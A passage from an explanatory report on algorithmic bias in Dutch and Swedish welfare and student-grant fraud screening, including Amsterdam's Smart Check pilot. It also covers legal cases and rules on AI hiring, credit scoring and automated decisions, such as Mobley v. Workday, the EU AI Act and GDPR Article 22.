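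According to the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection at finding violations. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the city's figure is right. In a random sample, 21% of recipients had broken a rule. With a 50% improvement, about 32 of every 100 people investigated would have broken a rule, though the other 68 would have done nothing wrong.

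Without the labels, the journalists could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about women or migrants, only that it flagged them more often. Some of their hypothetical people were also improbable, such as a recipient over 60 with a small child. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. The city had changed the variables four times before suspending the model in 2021, and later decided that language was an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

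Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have spotted the model's biases by examining its data categories before using it. This is plausible for language, an obvious proxy, but less so for parenthood, where the two tests gave very different results.

### Checks on student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays it, used a simple formula to help decide whose address to check. The formula gave higher scores to younger students, vocational students and students who lived near their parents, and it used no information about origin.

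In 2023 journalists reported that lawyers had defended 376 students whom DUO accused of misusing the grant, and that 367 of them had a migration background. The first report by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, cites this figure. Clients of a few lawyers aren't a representative sample, but the education minister suspended the formula and ordered an investigation. DUO hired Algorithm Audit to examine the whole process. Because DUO had no data on students' origins, the national statistics office matched DUO's records to population data and returned group totals. The table shows the results for 2014 from Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("preventing bias", 2024).

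| Stage | Students | With a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk by the formula | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Received a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

The formula was twice as likely to rate students with a non-European background high risk as students of Dutch origin, which agrees with the clustering analysis by Holstege and colleagues. The disparity grew most afterwards, when DUO's staff chose whom to visit. Among students the formula rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and mentioned work instructions as a possible cause, such as a rule against visiting student residences. The accounting firm PwC, which also investigated,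 concluded that staff carried out more checks in areas where many immigrants lived, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

Students with a non-European background were three times as likely as those of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found nothing wrong. But visits also found misuse by about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background, compared with about 17% of the others. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in the first group mostly to excessive checking, but that doesn't explain why a larger share of the checks found misuse. The students whom staff selected in the two groups may have differed, or investigators may have judged the same evidence more harshly in one group. The audit could not examine the visits themselves. Gaebler and Goel's test would be inconclusive here, because DUO checked one group more often and also found misuse in a larger share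 of those checks.

DUO still had to justify its formula, but the data protection authority found that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. In 2024 the government apologized for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about these failures and tried to avoid them. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the file to an investigator, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems among a larger share of those it investigated,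 and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in June 2025. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city released code and documents as soon as the journalists asked. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the total numbers of right and wrong flags by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood at each stage of the project.

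#### The design and the people consulted

The city used a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to understand. It relied on 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the MIT Technology Review story, says that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen those cases, so the labels could reflect the caseworkers' biases. The city also admitted that deciding whether a case had been worth investigating was partly subjective.

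The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that represents welfare recipients, objected. In response, the city dropped age and several other variables. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop the experiment, calling it disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

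#### The choice of a fairness measure

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The table shows the original model's results for people with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
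| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures give conflicting results. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city chose to equalize the measure in the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the measure in the last row because it thought that measure put too much weight on efficiency.

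A drawback of the city's choice is that innocent people in one group can be more likely to be flagged than those in the other, even when the same share of each group is wrongly flagged. The percentages in the table imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not merit investigation. If the city had succeeded and wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had a 28% chance of being flagged (15/53), and a non-Dutch one a 37% chance (15/40).

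#### Bias before and after reweighting

By the city's measure, the original model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do, and found that caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

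To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. A common version of this method gives each case the weight

w = (group's share × label's share) / share of cases with both

Suppose a dataset has 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and the labels mark 40 of the first group and 60 of the second as worth investigating. Each group is half of the data, and so is each label. The 60 non-Western applicants labelled worth investigating are 30% of the data, so each gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5)/0.3 = 0.83, and together they count as 50. The 40 Western applicants with the same label each get a weight of 1.25 and also count as 50. The model then trains on data in which both groups are labelled worth investigating at the same rate. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions.

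After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged similar shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and an internal test suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the two groups now differed more in how often a flag was wrong. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, also grew. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues only rules out removing every gap at once, and a more accurate model could narrow several together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem by comparing it to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one bias always increases another.

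#### The pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The biases now ran the other way.

| Stage | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals; women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch nationals; people with non-Western nationality; men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, first test | Little difference by nationality; men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch nationals; women (by 22%) |

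The model also failed at its main task. It led to more investigations than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Its threshold was probably part of the reason. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so a cutoff that suited the training data flagged too many applicants. A higher threshold might have fixed this, but the poorly chosen threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction.

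Chance may be part of the explanation. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 120 of 800 men and 146 of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher. Even if men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, a gap at least that large would arise about 8% of the time. The people who applied in 2023 may also have differed from those in the earlier data.

MIT Technology Review says that a caseworker also reviewed each pilot application, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot can't show whether Smart Check was more or less biased than caseworkers would have been with the same applicants. The city also could not reproduce all of its own figures when it repeated parts of its analysis for the journalists.

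#### Rival lessons

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said it would have been hard to justify a model with such biases. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to improve the model. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city, now rules out using AI to evaluate welfare applications.

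Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds it difficult that Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI consultant, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, called the project a bad idea before the pilot began. He warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also doubts that a government has the right to judge people by data on past behaviour, and suggests building software to find people entitled to welfare who don't claim it.

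Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council says its members distrusted the system from the start. She agrees that caseworkers discriminate too, but she and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the distrust that recipients face. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, objects that the city told the council about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. She thinks that when profiling is justified is a political and ethical question that no checklist can settle.

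The results support ending this pilot, because the model increased the number of investigations without making them more successful. The results are weaker evidence against such models in general. Berkers and Chen are right that the city should also measure and correct its caseworkers' bias, but de Zwart's and the council's objections would remain, since they would apply even to an accurate model.

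### Access to data

These audits all depended on what an agency was willing or obliged to release. Lighthouse Reports and its partners made more than 100 freedom of information requests in about a dozen countries. They contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam shared its code at the time. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, and Rotterdam had code for a bias test but had never run it.

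Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused to release details of the model it used to select benefit claims for investigation. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed figures that the social insurance inspectorate had collected for an earlier study. They reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The agency replied that its system complied with Swedish law and that disclosure could help fraudsters avoid detection. The argument about fraud has some force for features people can easily change, such as what they write on a form, but little for sex or country of birth. The agency stopped using the model in 2025, after the data protection authority began an inquiry.

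Amsterdam's arrangement, in which an agency runs outsiders' tests on its own records, protects applicants' privacy and could work elsewhere, but the auditors must trust the agency's numbers. The human rights institute avoided that problem by working on the tax authorities' computers. Few journalists or claimants' groups could expect such access.

### Fraud among people nobody investigated

None of these audits could establish how often each group broke the rules, because of the selective labels problem: agencies learn the truth only about people they check. Rotterdam checked some recipients at random but did not give the journalists the results by group. DUO's random sample was too small for Algorithm Audit to compare groups.

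Detecting a difference between groups does not require an enormous sample. If 3% of one group and 6% of another misuse a benefit, about 750 random checks in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Those 1,500 checks are roughly half the number of home visits DUO made in 2014. Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm* reports that when the minister suspended DUO's formula, he told the agency to select students only at random.

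The Dutch debate has since moved towards ending profiling altogether. In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which advises the government, urged it to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud and crime. The commission warned of structural discrimination and harm to the rule of law, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Algorithm Audit would still allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and without protected attributes.

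Random checks treat everyone alike and provide the missing data, but they disturb more innocent people. In the example above, more than 95% of the checks would involve someone who had done nothing wrong, compared with 56% of DUO's home visits in 2014. An agency could reduce the harm by asking for documents before it visits anyone, though it would then miss some misuse.

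## Law and court cases on testing, explanation and human review

Journalists and auditors could study the Dutch welfare systems only as far as the agencies allowed. A court can order a company to hand over its records, so a lawsuit might reveal more. But Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* reports that there has been little litigation over AI hiring tools, though more than 80% of US employers use them, according to surveys. One possible reason is that many applicants don't know when an employer uses such a tool. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have also turned to rules that require testing, explanations and human involvement, though they have recently delayed or dropped some of them.

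### Who must prove bias, and who answers for it?

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use screening tools from Workday, a maker of human resources software, and he says they all rejected him. His résumé listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college, which hinted at both his race and his age. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour, according to the complaint as summarized by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024).

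In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. A tool that uses only qualifications can still be biased, because qualifications can act as proxies for those traits. The rulings up to July 2026 settle which claims can go ahead and what evidence the parties must share, but not whether the tools are biased.

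#### Whether a software company can be liable

The federal laws against employment discrimination cover employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. Workday argued that a software vendor is none of these. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July 2024 she ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed it one of their traditional tasks, rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She distinguished this from software that applies an employer's own criteria by rote. She also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

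Lin supported her reading with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the rejections to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, it appeared that nobody would be. The ruling leaves employers responsible for hiring they delegate.

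She dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination, so the case now depends on disparate impact. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a law review article, describes how the burden of proof moves in such cases:

1. The plaintiff identifies a specific neutral practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
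3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its needs without such an effect.

#### What the applicants would have to show

Mobley needed only a plausible claim to survive a motion to dismiss. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin pointed to the number and timing of his rejections and to his allegation that Workday's systems rely on biased training data. The rejections would be weak proof of bias. If every application had a 3% chance of success, an applicant who faced no discrimination would still fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that software made the decision but doesn't show why.

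The plaintiffs will need to compare groups of applicants, which is difficult across thousands of employers. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a preliminary nationwide collective action. People aged 40 and over can join if they have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 without advancing. Workday speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that she considered the claims suitable for collective treatment, at least at this early stage, even though employers may have used the tools differently.

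Those differences could matter a great deal at trial. The table shows two hypothetical employers that each treat both age groups alike.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A, which advances 50% of applicants | 400 of 800 | 100 of 200 |
| Employer B, which advances 10% of applicants | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 |
| Both employers together | 420 of 1,000 = 42% | 180 of 1,000 = 18% |

In the pooled figures, the older group's rate is 43% of the younger group's, far below the four-fifths threshold, because more of the older people applied to the selective employer. Pooling can also hide real discrimination in the same way. The plaintiffs therefore need data from each employer and, ideally, for each job.

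#### Who holds the evidence

In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided which records Workday must hand over.

| Evidence | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data | Workday can withhold it | Lawyers chose the data and used the results to give legal advice |
| Applicant data belonging to Workday's customers | Workday need not produce it | Workday has no legal right to obtain the data on demand |
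| Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce | Workday must produce them | It uses the same AI tools itself, so the reports may show what it knew about disparities |

Some of the employers the plaintiffs asked for applicant data had referred them to Workday. Beeler encouraged both sides to find a solution.

Workday tells the public that it tests its products rigorously, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not oblige it to reveal the results. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to have their lawyers direct bias testing so that it stays confidential. Confidentiality may encourage companies to look for problems they would otherwise avoid finding. It also lets a company advertise its testing while keeping the results from the people it rejected.

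European law makes it easier to begin a discrimination claim. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the other party, as in the Dutch human rights institute's findings on childcare benefits, but the claimant still needs those initial facts. In *Meister*, a 2012 case about a rejected job applicant in Germany, the EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that the employer's refusal to give her any information could count against it.

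#### The rulings of 2026

Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin rejected it in March 2026. According to HR Dive (2026), she found the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) long-standing interpretation that applicants can bring such claims persuasive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. If a higher court later agrees with Workday, the federal age claims could fail regardless of the evidence.

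On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that under this law Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable. Lin also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, argue that the software can detect signs of illness such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and a claim that Workday is liable as an employer for its own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women, older people and people with disabilities remain.

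#### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While this case has moved forward, the US government has turned against disparate impact, the legal theory behind it. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which required agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority they could. The EEOC then told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact, and it plans to withdraw its guidelines on employee selection, the source of the four-fifths rule. The Federal Trade Commission also turned away from the theory in August 2026. The EEOC had earlier filed a brief supporting Mobley, but even before the executive order it had never sued an employer over the use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

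The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, has adopted a rule under which the federal law against credit discrimination no longer covers disparate impact. The bureau cites the law's wording, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes and does not mention effects. Opponents have sued, pointing out that federal lending rules had recognized disparate impact since the 1970s and that congressional reports from the time supported this reading. Under the new rule, a lender that scored applicants by their college's default rate, as Earnest allegedly did, would not break this federal law unless it meant to disadvantage a protected group.

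The administration's main argument is that disparate impact liability pushes companies to treat people differently by race. A company that fears a lawsuit over unequal results may adjust its decisions until the results look equal, even if its original criteria were sound. The worry is reasonable, because the lender with perfect foresight in this report's first example would fail the four-fifths rule without making any mistakes. Defenders reply that a gap in results only starts the inquiry and that an employer with a good justification wins. They also argue that disparate impact claims uncover prejudice that nobody admits to. The AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a lobby for older Americans, has supported the applicants in the Workday case.

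The case for disparate impact liability seems stronger for automated systems than for human decisions, because a model has no intentions and its developers may not know which patterns it has learned. If the law covered only disparate treatment, a company that unknowingly trained a model on prejudiced ratings would usually escape liability, and it would have a reason not to check. Critics are right, though, that a defence is expensive if it succeeds only after years of litigation, so some companies will change sound criteria to avoid being sued.

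The federal retreat from disparate impact has limits. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, so agencies can stop enforcing it but cannot repeal it, and private plaintiffs can still sue. States can also act, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have made a company's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to its defence against a discrimination claim. But private plaintiffs lack a federal agency's investigative powers, and the dispute over Workday's records shows how this can hinder them.

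#### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them every year, even if no one has complained. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows employers to keep using a tool that shows a large gap. It also doesn't require testing by age or disability, two of the main grounds in the Workday case.

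Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied New York City's Local Law 144 by having student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgment or weighs heavily in the decision, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an employer that ignored the law from one that the law does not cover.

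Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. An employer can sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, which creates the problem shown in the table of two employers above. Mandatory testing could still be useful, but New York's experience suggests that it needs a clear definition of who must test and an agency that checks compliance.

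### May protected data be used to find and correct bias?

Auditors often lack data on group membership, sometimes because the law restricts collecting it. US lending rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race. However, lenders must ask on mortgage applications, and they may ask when running certain tests of their own compliance. The lender in the first section could therefore ask the 27-year-old woman her race for such a test, but not to decide on her loan. Many lenders instead guess race from names and addresses, which introduces the kind of errors that the study of tax audits had to correct for.

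#### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include most of those that select job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. Article 10 requires developers to document where their data came from, how they prepared it and what they assumed it measures. They must examine it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

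These duties address several problems described earlier. A developer who had to state what its labels measure might have noticed that the cost of care is not the same as illness. But Article 10 does not specify a fairness measure or the largest acceptable gap. A developer could also run every statistical check on its data and still miss label bias.

#### The new rule on sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so the rules conflict most with testing for bias by ethnicity, religion or disability. Guessing sensitive information from other data, instead of recording it directly, would probably not avoid the rules, because the EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal sensitive information can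 receive the same protection.

The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias in exceptional cases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to developers of other AI systems and to organizations that use AI. A bank that buys a credit model can now rely on it, as can a city that runs one. They must meet the same conditions as the developer:

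- The use must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be unable to do the job.
- The organization must limit reuse of the data, protect it with measures such as replacing names with codes, and control who sees it.
- It may not pass the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended, whichever comes first.
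- It must record why it needed the data.

The permission "does not create any obligation" for newly covered organizations to look for bias, so a bank can still decline to check unless another law requires it to.

Two of the safeguards may make good audits harder. The ban on access by other parties could keep out independent auditors, unless they work on the organization's behalf in a way the law accepts. Early deletion makes it difficult to tell whether a corrected bias has returned or reversed, as it did in Amsterdam. One way to avoid both problems is to have a national statistics office do the matching, as in the student grant audit.

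#### The privacy objection

People have good reasons not to want a company to record their ethnicity or health, even for a benevolent purpose. Someone may steal the data or use it for something else, and the people an audit is meant to protect would suffer most. In the Netherlands, detailed population registers helped the German occupiers find Jews during the Second World War. More recently, the Dutch tax authorities kept information on the second nationality of about 1.4 million people for years after they should have deleted it.

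The European Commission had proposed letting developers and users of all AI systems process sensitive data to detect bias, subject to "appropriate safeguards", in the Council of the European Union's summary. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended that such use remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text follows that advice. This seems a sensible compromise for data on ethnicity in a low-stakes system, such as one that recommends films. It is less satisfying for a system that decides on benefits, because a public body may lawfully choose not to measure a harm that no one else could measure.

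#### Waiting until December 2027

Article 10 is not yet binding. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that would help companies comply and the national authorities that would supervise them were late. Developers can use Article 4a now to prepare.

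If a developer puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. The developer can keep selling copies of the unchanged tool to new customers. A private employer could therefore use an old, untested model indefinitely without breaking these rules, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply to the employer's decisions. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

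#### When correcting for race is discrimination

US law also limits what a company can do after it finds a gap. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, tested firefighters for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 White candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%), so the Black pass rate was 54% of the White rate. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and discarded the results. Firefighters who had done well sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. It held that the city had treated them differently because of race, and that this required strong evidence that keeping the results would have made the city liable for disparate impact, which the city did not have.

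The same conflict arises when a model produces unequal results. The options below differ in how directly they use race.

| Response to a gap | Likely position in US employment law |
|---|---|
| Measure the gap by race | Generally lawful |
| Replace a faulty label for everyone | Generally lawful, even if the gap prompted the change |
| Choose the fairer of two equally accurate models before use | Probably lawful, though critics may call the choice itself race-based |
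| Discard results after people have taken the test | Unlawful without the strong evidence required in *Ricci* |
| Set a lower cutoff score for one race | Forbidden for employment tests since 1991 |

The court in *Ricci* said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity, which favours checking for bias early. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many race-conscious steps in building a model do not treat any individual differently and so are not disparate treatment. For example, if two models are each right 85% of the time, but one advances Black applicants at 60% of the White rate and the other at 85% of it, nobody has a right to the first model's decisions.

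Courts have not settled how far this argument goes, and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions has made companies more cautious. Amsterdam's method, which weights past cases by the applicant's group, would be harder to defend in the United States than in Europe. More accurate labels are the safest remedy because they improve the decision for everyone. But they do not help when the labels are already accurate and the gap reflects an unequal society. In those cases, US law leaves little room to correct by race.

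### What is owed to the person judged?

A person refused a loan or a job may care more about her own case than about group statistics. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Other articles entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

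#### SCHUFA and the credit score

The GDPR's restriction on decisions based "solely" on automated processing seemed easy to avoid. A credit agency could argue that it only calculates a score, and a bank could argue that its staff make the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, made the first argument after a bank refused a woman a loan and she asked how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret.

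In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen and the credit agency would not have to explain it. US judge Rita Lin used similar reasoning in the Workday case seven months later, though she was interpreting anti-discrimination law rather than data protection law. Both rulings make it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by saying that it only supplied a recommendation.

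The judgment did not ban credit scores, but sent the case back to a German court to consider whether national law validly allowed them. It also did not specify how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The ruling probably applies if staff reject nearly everyone below a threshold, but may not if the score is one of several factors they weigh.

#### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

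In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an adequate explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information firm, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not, because she could not understand it. If the firm believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs her rights against the firm's.

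Under this standard, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her if she had €3,000 less debt. If she does not have that debt, she can show that the record is wrong. But she could not learn from this answer whether women need lower debts than men in similar circumstances to be approved, because she would have to compare her case with other people's. The models' written explanations in the résumé experiments had the same limitation.

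An explanation can still expose prejudice when a system uses group membership directly. An accurate explanation of how the St George's program worked would have revealed its penalty for non-European names. Explanations are therefore most useful for finding factual errors and crude rules. Finding hidden proxies requires comparisons between groups, which Article 10 is supposed to encourage.

#### The fine against Uber

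In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automated decisions about its drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated them if the low reviews persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive.

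The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The board adds that Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed against the fine, and that no court has given a final judgment. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, describes the fine as the second largest under the GDPR. Uber called it disproportionate and told Reuters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions.

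The authority did not have to show that the system was biased or that any particular driver was innocent. This makes Article 22 easier to enforce than discrimination law, but it also means the findings do not show whether customer reviews reflected prejudice against some drivers, as supervisors' ratings can.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and the information to reach a different decision. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had taken part in the decisions, but the court concluded that their role had been little more than symbolic.

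#### Colorado and California

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but employers usually don't have to explain a rejection. In a separate California lawsuit, job applicants accuse the software company Eightfold AI of collecting information without their knowledge and using it to rank candidates by their "likelihood of success". HR Dive lists the case with Workday's as a prominent test of AI in hiring.

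Colorado's 2024 law would have gone further than any other state's. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and it required users to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact. Companies objected to the cost and to the vagueness of "reasonable care". President Trump criticized the law by name in a December 2025 executive order, arguing that it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects. Colorado postponed the law and then replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. The new version, due to start on 1 January 2027, drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. It keeps duties to notify people, explain unfavourable decisions, let people correct wrong data and offer human review.

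California's privacy agency has written rules that take effect on the same date for businesses already using automated systems for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. The table compares the two sets of rules.

| | Colorado | California |
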